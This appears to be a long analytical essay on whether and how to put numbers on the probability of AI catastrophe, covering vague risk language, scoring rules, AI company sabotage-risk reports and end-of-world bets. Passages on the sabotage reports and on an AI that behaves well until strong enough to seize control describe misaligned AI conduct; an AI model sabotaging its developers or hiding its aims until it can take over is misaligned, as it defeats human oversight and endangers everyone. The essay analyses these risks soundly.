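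Vague phrases also protect the people who use them. At a June 2026 conference, Philip Tetlock said that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He added that well-known experts have little reason to give figures, because the "best they can do is tie" and they lose status if they are wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

On 28 January 2022, President Biden described a Russian invasion of Ukraine as "a distinct possibility". Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, had put the chance of an invasion in 2022 at 34% in mid-December 2021. They put it at 45% on the day Biden spoke, and it jumped to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The figures show when the forecasters became more worried and by how much, whereas "a distinct possibility" would have fitted all three forecasts. One invasion cannot show that the forecasters were well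 calibrated.

### How much accuracy rounding costs

Vague words would do little harm if forecasters could not tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance. Friedman and colleagues tested whether they could, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, the volunteers answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

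They first measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and scored everything again. Two bins correspond to reports that say only "we judge that this will happen", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the lists of phrases that US intelligence agencies recommend. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, which measures the loss of accuracy.

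| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven official US phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained people working in groups | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original error scores were so low that a small added error multiplied them. Their median loss from using two bins was still 142%. On average they could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability. Forecasters gained more from precision if they had an hour's training or worked in a team, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

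These results are strong evidence against using two or three categories but much weaker evidence against using seven, since rounding to the official phrases lowered the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. However, the test assumed that readers knew exactly which range each phrase stood for, and Heuer's officers did not. In practice, readers lose information when the writer rounds the forecast and again when they misunderstand the phrase.

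The forecasts were also short-term, made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether precision helps over several years, while questions about AI catastrophe cover decades.

The results for small probabilities matter most for AI, because many of the figures in dispute are small. The lowest of the seven equal bins runs from 0% to 14%, so rounding would turn a forecast of 10%, the AIRO programs' "under 5%" and the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction all into 7%. Rounding within this bin made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to give early warning of mass killings, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

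Among forecasters in general, however, rounding very small and very large estimates made the average score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. Many ordinary forecasters were evidently too confident near 0% and 100%, and rounding corrected some of that. Precise small probabilities are therefore worth having from people who have shown they can produce them. As Narayanan and Kapoor complain, nobody has yet shown that skill for events like human extinction.

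### "Very low" in AI companies' risk reports

AI companies now publish assessments much like those of intelligence agencies, often in similar language. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Less than a year later, Evan Hubinger, one of the two colleagues who reviewed the report internally, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The two statements are compatible, because the report covered the models Anthropic had released by the summer of 2025 and Hubinger was talking about anything that anyone builds by 2036. But a reader who takes "very low" as Anthropic's view of the danger from AI in general has misunderstood the report.

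METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment and agreed with it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states its main conclusion as "low" risk in some places and "very low" risk in others.

The words changed little over the following year:

- In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed in the same words, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.
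- In April Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".
- In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the published safety document for two more models, because its summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and a later section gave it as "very low".
- In August Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

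Readers can follow the direction of these changes but not their size. If "very low" meant one in a million in February, the risk in April could have been twice or a thousand times as high and still been called "very low". Readers also can't tell how serious the mistake in June was.

METR came close to giving "very low" a number when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's reporting in February, on the danger that Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that someone who chose it could have meant any probability from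 0% to 50%. METR asked Anthropic to add an option closer to "very low", such as "<1% chance", or to let people write any percentage.

Five of the 16 had at first chosen a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly said so. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR did not say what probability it meant by "very low" either. Even exact answers to the survey would have measured only what the model could do, which is one step in estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

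The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worked through Anthropic's August assessment claim by claim. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. Calculating the total risk means multiplying these three estimates for each type and adding up the results, but Anthropic gives the estimates in words. It says a model is "very unlikely" to have a severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the resulting catastrophe.

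Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60%, and another takes them to mean 0.5% and 80%. If the safeguards either work completely or fail completely, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 5% × 0.4 = 2% for the first reader and 0.5% × 0.2 = 0.1% for the second. Their answers differ by a factor of twenty, even though they read the same words.

Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's separate claims add up to a "very low" risk, and that the company chose "low" because it was uncertain about them. He agreed with that choice, and it makes sense mathematically. Suppose a company is 90% sure of its safety argument and thinks the risk is 0.1% if the argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, nearly six times the risk if the argument is right. Most of that 0.59% comes from the possibility that the argument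 is wrong.

Readers who see the word "low" cannot tell whether the company found a new danger or became less sure of its old reasoning. Friedman and colleagues describe the same confusion in intelligence reports, where analysts mix up probability with confidence. The two are different, since most people are highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An outside reviewer might have asked Anthropic about the difference, but the trust with the power to request an external review of the August report had not done so.

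### False precision

The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that it preferred words because exact ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Cosmos Institute makes a similar complaint about AI, comparing today's figures with a probability calculated three and a half centuries ago. Both kinds of figure look equally solid, but anyone could check the old one by repeating the calculation from the same sources, while nobody can do that for a figure like Hubinger's.

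*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested some of these worries on national security professionals. Participants who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering further information, so numbers seem to help people who read forecasts. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if their judgement was poor to begin with.

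Extra digits add nothing if the forecaster can't support them. In *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a hypothetical forecaster named Omar gives North Korea a 24.566% chance of testing a missile, and the question is at what point his digits become noise. With a large set of settled forecasts, researchers can find out by rounding them more and more coarsely until the scores get worse, much as Friedman and colleagues did. Nobody can do that for AI extinction, so forecasters have to judge how much precision they can justify.

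If, as before, a forecaster's 10% could be anywhere from about 1% to 53%, arguing over whether to say 8% or 12% would be pointless.

A forecaster who gives a range should also give a single number, because someone who is unsure which probability is right can still average the candidates. If 1%, 10% and 53% seem equally plausible, the average is about 21%. That is the figure to use in a decision, and it is about twice the "best estimate" of 10%. People who say "10%, but I'm very unsure" should therefore make clear whether the 10% already accounts for their doubts. If it is only the middle of their range, their doubts should usually make them more worried, because the probability has much more room to be higher than to be lower.

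How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. The licensing scheme described earlier is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. Nearly all of this forecaster's range is above that, so a better estimate would probably not change the decision. A long pause in AI development might be worthwhile only above 20%. The forecaster's average is barely above that, so a small change in the assumptions would reverse the answer, and the forecaster should not present the number as settling the matter.

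Companies that prefer words could adopt defined categories suited to rare disasters, with boundaries a factor of ten apart: below 0.1%, from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10%, and above 10%. Seven equal slices of the percentage scale would be a poor choice, because they separate 45% from 60% but not 10% from one in a million. With the factor-of-ten categories, the forecaster in the example would have to name the top two. That is not very precise, but readers would at least learn that the forecaster puts the chance above 1%, which they cannot learn from "low".

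## Can a probability of catastrophe be checked?

Nobody will be able to score an extinction forecast that comes true. Tetlock usually ties a forecast to something measurable, sets a deadline and waits, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. If humanity is still alive at the deadline, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance can fairly reply that they expected survival.

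Extinction questions also give forecasters an incentive to understate the risk. Their forecasts can be scored only if people survive, and in that case the lowest probability always gets the best score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% but wants the best score should report zero. The problem is smaller for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, because the survivors could still score the forecasts.

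Survival gives a little evidence about which forecast of catastrophe was right. Suppose a reader thinks a 10% forecast and a 0.1% forecast for September 2036 are equally likely to be right. If people are still here on that date, the reader should raise the probability of the 0.1% forecast to about 53%, since survival had a 99.9% chance under that forecast and a 90% chance under the other. If the higher forecast had been 99%, survival would shift the odds against it by a factor of about 100. Survival can therefore be strong evidence against an extreme forecast, but it is only weak evidence against a 10% one.

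### Numbers that cannot all be true

A person's probabilities must be consistent with one another, and anyone can check this without waiting for the predicted event. Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, unintentionally gives a good example in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using forecasts of AI catastrophe in policy.

Hickman puts the risk from AI at 10% and imagines a sceptic who puts it at one in a million. Both agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. Hickman gives it an 80% chance and would raise hers only to 10.2%. She wants to show that the size of each person's revision reveals how strongly they had expected the attack.

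The sceptic's three numbers contradict each other. By the law of total probability, the overall risk has to include the cases in which the attack happens, and those cases alone contribute

1% × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,

which is ten times the one in a million that the sceptic started with. At least one number has to change. If the sceptic keeps the one in a million and the 1%, the risk after an attack can be no higher than one in ten thousand, and it can be that high only if catastrophe is impossible without an attack. Hickman calls the sceptic's revision a "10x update", though going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold increase. A tenfold increase, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent, so this may just be a slip.

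Her numbers pass the test. If she is at 10% now and would be at 10.2% after an attack, which she considers 80% likely, she must be at 9.2% if no attack comes, because 0.8 × 10.2% + 0.2 × 9.2% = 10%. The drop is small, so a listener can infer that she does not regard the attack as an important clue.

The contradiction in the sceptic's position only becomes visible when all three parts have figures. Without them, it sounds reasonable to say that the risk is negligible, that an attack like that is unlikely, and that one would reconsider if it happened. Plenty of people probably hold a view like this. The same rule applies to people who expect to become more worried. Someone who says 1% today but is sure they will say 5% next year should say 5% today.

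The test is easy to pass, since a person who assigns zero probability to every disaster is consistent, and so is one who assigns 90% to extinction and adjusts their other probabilities to match. Checking for contradictions can show that somebody has made a mistake, but forecasters need outcomes to tell which of two consistent people is closer to the truth.

### How scores work

Besides the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters use the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, and worse ones score lower. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores −0.11 if it doesn't happen and −2.3 if it does. Someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance scores almost zero if it doesn't happen and −13.8 if it does.

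Statisticians call both scores *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters get the best score on average only by reporting what they believe. With the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the average penalty they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q. The last term comes from the event's unpredictability, and the forecaster can't change it.

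The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for giving a rare event zero probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) works through a case in which the true chance is 0.1%, similar to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake around L'Aquila in Italy in the days before one struck. On average, a forecaster who says zero gets a better Brier score than one who says 0.3%, because zero is closer to 0.1% in absolute terms. Under the logarithmic score, a single earthquake would give the forecaster who said zero an infinitely bad score. For this reason, anyone who cares about disasters should probably prefer the logarithmic score.

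Questions about common events can also outweigh questions about rare ones in an average score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half about coin-flip events and half about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the coin flips gets a better score, about 0.1. Someone who used these scores to choose an adviser on catastrophes would pick the wrong forecaster.

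Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that the logarithmic score is biased. It penalizes underestimates of rare events so harshly, they say, that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should rationally report the higher end of it. But they correctly note in a footnote that the forecaster does best by reporting the average of the range. That average is also the figure to use in a decision, so the score doesn't inflate the forecast.

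### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against track records is a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% for an event whose true chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

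These counts assume that F and G forecast *different* events. F might then get a run of surprising outcomes and G a run of easy ones, and it takes an enormous number of questions for that luck to even out. If they answer the *same* questions, they give identical answers to 99% of them, so their luck on those cancels exactly. Only the difference between their scores matters, and Serafini and colleagues give general formulas for its average and variance.

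Call G's floor ε, which here is 0.01. Averaged over all questions, F's lead per question is about ε²/4 with the logarithmic score, and the variance of that lead is also about ε²/4. With the Brier score the lead is about ε³/3 and its variance about ε⁴/3. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the total lead has to be 1.645 times its standard deviation, so the number of questions is

N = 1.645² × variance ÷ lead².

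That gives about 10.8/ε² for the logarithmic score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below the floor, all of them are useful, and the numbers fall to about 10.8/ε and 8.1/ε.

| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, 1% floor (Narayanan and Kapoor) | on the order of 100 million | on the order of 1 trillion |
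| The same questions, 1% floor | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same questions, all truly below 1%, 1% floor | about 1,100 | about 800 |
| The same questions, all truly below one in a million, one-in-a-million floor | about 11 million | about 8 million |

In each of the last three rows, only four or five of the events that G overestimates would happen, and the result depends on them. The formula treats the total lead as a bell curve, which slightly overstates F's chance of being ahead when there are so few events. At these counts, that chance is nearer 93% than 95%.

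So it is wrong to call a 1% floor "undetectable." Eleven hundred rare-event questions is a lot, but weather services and insurers handle that many, and AI programs can answer them cheaply. Crude exaggeration takes fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, their own forecasts implied only a 5% chance of that result. When one forecaster habitually says 10% where another says 1%, 30 to 70 shared questions would usually be enough to show which is right.

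Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about very small probabilities, since telling one in a million from one in 100,000 takes an impractical number of questions. The calculation also assumes that the events are unrelated, but most AI disasters share causes, such as faster progress than anyone expected, so a thousand questions about AI might be only as informative as a few dozen independent ones. And it assumes a perfect record of what happened. Suppose forecaster F correctly gives 10,000 events a one-in-a-million chance each and forecaster G gives each 1%. None of them happens, but the organisers wrongly record 20 as having happened. F's total logarithmic score is about −276 and G's about −192, so the recording errors give the worse forecaster the better score.

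A forecaster's record on other rare events could show that they habitually inflate small probabilities, which would be a good reason to discount their figure for AI. But even a flawless record couldn't show that they understand superintelligence.

Short track records tend to favour forecasters who underestimate rare disasters. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers a world with a 2% chance each year of a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic. One takes 50 years on average to arrive, and until then people who correctly say 2% have a worse record than people who say roughly zero. After a disaster, people usually make the opposite error and favour those who overestimate the risk. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the extreme events that happened will discredit even the most skilful, because someone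 who predicts disaster every year looks best on that test. A fair record has to include every year, whether or not a disaster happened.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers a more direct check, because it asked the same people about the next few years and about human extinction. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were almost equally accurate on them. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

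Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, so this is partly Sempere's problem again. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

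Nearly everyone was too slow on AI. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
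| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each line, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the outcomes as independent when rapid AI progress lay behind all of them. The results support only the weaker conclusion that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI was moving, though neither group had a good one. Forecasters were not simply too cautious about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was and machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

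These results undercut advice that Narayanan and Kapoor gave in 2024. They wrote that anyone who gives weight to the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' figures, which were much lower than the AI experts', because forecasting specialists generally outperform subject experts. In this tournament the superforecasters did not outperform the subject experts, and on AI they did worse.

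That does not make the experts' extinction figures right, because a person can be correct about the speed of AI and mistaken about its danger. The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their view of the long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Only 38 questions had answers, and few of them were about AI, so the comparison could have missed a modest link. So far, neither side can claim that the most accurate forecasters agree with it.

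More results will arrive in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Things they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites another underestimate: in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems,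 a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year.

Forecasters who predict the speed of AI progress well may not do as well on the other questions that affect the chance of catastrophe. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a much-admired set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The technical predictions, such as chatbots turning into agents, mostly held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. The chance of a catastrophe depends on both kinds of development, since what governments do matters a great deal. Nardo thinks the harder, non-technical questions will increasingly decide how AI turns out.

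### Forecasting smaller disasters

Nobody can wait for the end of the world to check a forecast of it, but forecasters can be graded on their predictions of lesser harms. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project from which Harford took his figures, is an attempt to do this. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it with *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) in the week of Hubinger's post.

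Four leading AI models act as the forecasters. Each one searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of sources. The institute publishes the median and repeats the process every week. On 10 September 2026 the median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford's "less than 5 per cent" for 2050 probably came from a later run.

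The models also forecast the total harm from AI incidents, cyberattacks, epidemics that people cause, and misaligned AI systems, at several levels of severity. Each level is defined by a number of deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford hopes that these smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks". The lowest levels should produce some outcomes within a few years, so people will be able to check the models' forecasts for them.

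How much smaller AI incidents reveal about the chance of a catastrophe depends on an extrapolation. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI incidents kill at least a thousand people by some date, and thinks each tenfold higher death toll is a quarter as likely as the one before. A billion deaths is six steps up, so its chance is 40% × (1/4)⁶, or about 0.01%. If each step halves the probability instead, the chance is about 0.6%, more than sixty times higher. A decade of incidents might show which pattern holds between a thousand deaths and ten thousand, but it would provide almost no evidence about the higher steps.

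Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this sort of extrapolation works for asteroids, because large rocks follow the same physics as small ones. It might also work for some AI harms, since using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack today might be a smaller version of using a better system to cause a pandemic. But an AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to seize control would cause no minor incidents to count beforehand. Smaller losses are therefore a better guide to the danger of people misusing AI than to the danger of such a takeover, which worries Hubinger most.

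The AI forecasters have a respectable record. The institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of ordinary forecasting questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs on the same questions, the kind of comparison that F and G needed. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

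Those were ordinary questions, though, and Alexander reports that AI forecasters underestimate AI progress just as people do. AIRO's four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, while a panel of human experts gave 2% on a similar question a few months earlier.

### Grading forecasters against each other

For questions that won't be answered in anyone's lifetime, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which is described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into groups that can't communicate. Each person earns a prize for getting close to the other group's median forecast. If the people in the other group are competent and trying hard, their median should be near the truth, so the best way to predict it is to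 work out the truth.

The obvious flaw in rewarding forecasters for matching each other is that any shared answer scores well. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all write zero, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious work, and in each case nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. They can avoid this if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, because the others then have to do it too to match that person.

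In a June 2021 test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 members of the public answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on real outcomes. The reciprocal group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that accuracy would earn them nothing. On the main measure, the reciprocal group was as accurate as the group judged on real outcomes, and both were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group judged on real outcomes.

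This is good evidence that the method makes people try. But the questions had answers within four weeks, and participants could look up plenty of relevant data. Nobody can run the same test on extinction by 2100, so the case for using the method on that question rests on the theory.

The theory assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this when there is so little evidence to study. They also question its assumption that forecasters have no easier way to guess what the others will say, since the first tournament's published medians now give them one.

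Karger and colleagues' model shows how much the incentive to match other forecasters could distort a report. In the model, a forecaster cares about both being right and matching the other group. If the two matter equally, the best report is halfway between the forecaster's own estimate and the answer they expect from the other group. Normally these are the same number, because the forecaster expects the others to discover the same truth. But suppose someone believes the risk of extinction is 10% and expects the other group to stay near the superforecasters' published median of 0.38%. Their best report is about 5.2%. If they care only about the prize for matching, it is 0.38%, and the results don't reflect their real opinion.

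*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to the question that AI researchers had answered in the 2023 survey. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones but did not give higher figures. The models seem more likely to have learned the figure of about 10% from similar collections of text, in which it is one of the most quoted figures, than to have reached it by independent reasoning.

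Organisers can make forecasters less likely to anchor on a published figure by asking about events that have none. They can also have outside judges grade the forecasters' written reasons, which Karger and colleagues suggest as a guard against laziness. Tetlock, who helped devise reciprocal scoring, has a more modest aim for it than settling the odds of extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which he wrote with Karger and Atanasov, argues that even small improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead could save an enormous number of lives.

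## Can people bet on catastrophe?

A bet normally gives some idea of how confident the bettors are. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. This does not work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. A ticket that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worthless to its holder whether the chance is 1% or 99%, and its seller would never have to pay out.

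### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on catastrophe by having the optimist pay in advance. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 straight away, which Yudkowsky can spend before the end if he is right. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth.

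The terms imply a break-even probability. Suppose the pessimist receives a sum S now and must repay R after T years if people survive. Let r be the yearly interest, after inflation, that the pessimist could earn on the money in the meantime, and let p be the pessimist's probability of extinction. By the due date S has grown to S(1 + r)^T, and the expected repayment is (1 − p)R. The two are equal when

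p = 1 − (S ÷ R) × (1 + r)^T

With no interest, Yudkowsky would break even at p = 50%. At 3% interest over 13 years, $100 grows to about $147, and the break-even probability falls to about 27%. At 5.5%, it grows to $200, enough to repay the debt, so the break-even probability is zero. An observer therefore can't work out the pessimist's probability from the bet's terms without knowing what the pessimist could do with the money.

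Caplan's side of the bet is even less informative. He called it mainly a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5%, because at higher rates he could double his money without Yudkowsky. Someone who put extinction at 40% but meant to save the $100 until 2030 anyway could reasonably have taken Caplan's side, because any other investment would be just as worthless after extinction.

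The economist Scott Sumner commented under Caplan's post that the bet looked like an ordinary loan, and asked whether he would still owe his mortgage if the world ended. A bank borrower also escapes repayment if everyone dies, so a pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% after inflation should prefer a bank loan to the bet, however likely they think extinction is. Sumner thought the point of the bet was for two well-known people to go on record in a way that would attract attention.

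Yudkowsky said he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on the world's survival. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match between a computer and a human champion and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky stressed that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance" on his part. The best-known bet on AI extinction is therefore almost no evidence of what either man thought the probability was.

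### Later bets and the problem of trust

Vasco Grilo made a larger bet in 2024, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). He paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, owes Grilo or a charity of his choice €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if Colbourn or any of his heirs are still alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn also made a bet with Caplan in 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) wrote that nobody else had tried to make the Yudkowsky bet with him until then, but Colbourn had said two years earlier that he had tried to interest Caplan and failed.

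| Bet | Paid now | Owed if people survive, before inflation | Due | Implied interest per year, after inflation | Pessimist's break-even at 3% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 2030 | 5.5% | 27% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 21% | 44% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 2030 | at least 19% | about 44% |

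None of the three bets has come due. Colbourn's terms are far worse than Yudkowsky's, because he has to repay double within four years. He put the chance of extinction before the first repayment at about 50%, at which the bet roughly breaks even. But he said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger, and he thought €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028. Other readers said he could borrow the money on better terms. He replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10%.

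Grilo assumed that he could otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by the due date, so he needed only a 60% chance of receiving the €20,000. His acceptance shows that he put the chance of either extinction or Colbourn failing to pay below 40%. Nobody could have inferred from the bet that his actual estimate of extinction risk was one in ten million a year.

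For nearly a year, Colbourn had offered on X to bet up to $250,000 on similar terms, and he had found one taker, for about $30. After Grilo's post, several people offered to bet against Colbourn, one of them for a six-figure sum, but they struggled to find a way to guarantee that he would pay. He had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. A third party could hold the money, but he would then have to lock up twice what he received, which would leave him with less to spend before the catastrophe than if he hadn't bet. If he spent everything, the other side would have to rely on his honesty and future earnings. Pessimists also have less reason to keep enough money to repay the more likely they think catastrophe is.

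Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. That criticism applies only to people who think extinction is very likely in the near future. Someone who gives it a 10% chance within a decade, the lower bound of Hubinger's figure, would on average be spared a tenth of what they owe on a ten-year loan. That justifies paying only about 1% a year in interest after inflation, and hardly any lender charges so little. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should be willing to pay about 7%, and Caplan's criticism is fair for them, although they would also have to think about how they would live with the debt if the world survived.

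These bets give weak support to the case for single numbers. Each bettor needs a probability to judge the terms, and betting in public has some of the same value as stating a figure in public. But in all three cases, onlookers learned more from what the bettors wrote than from the terms they accepted.

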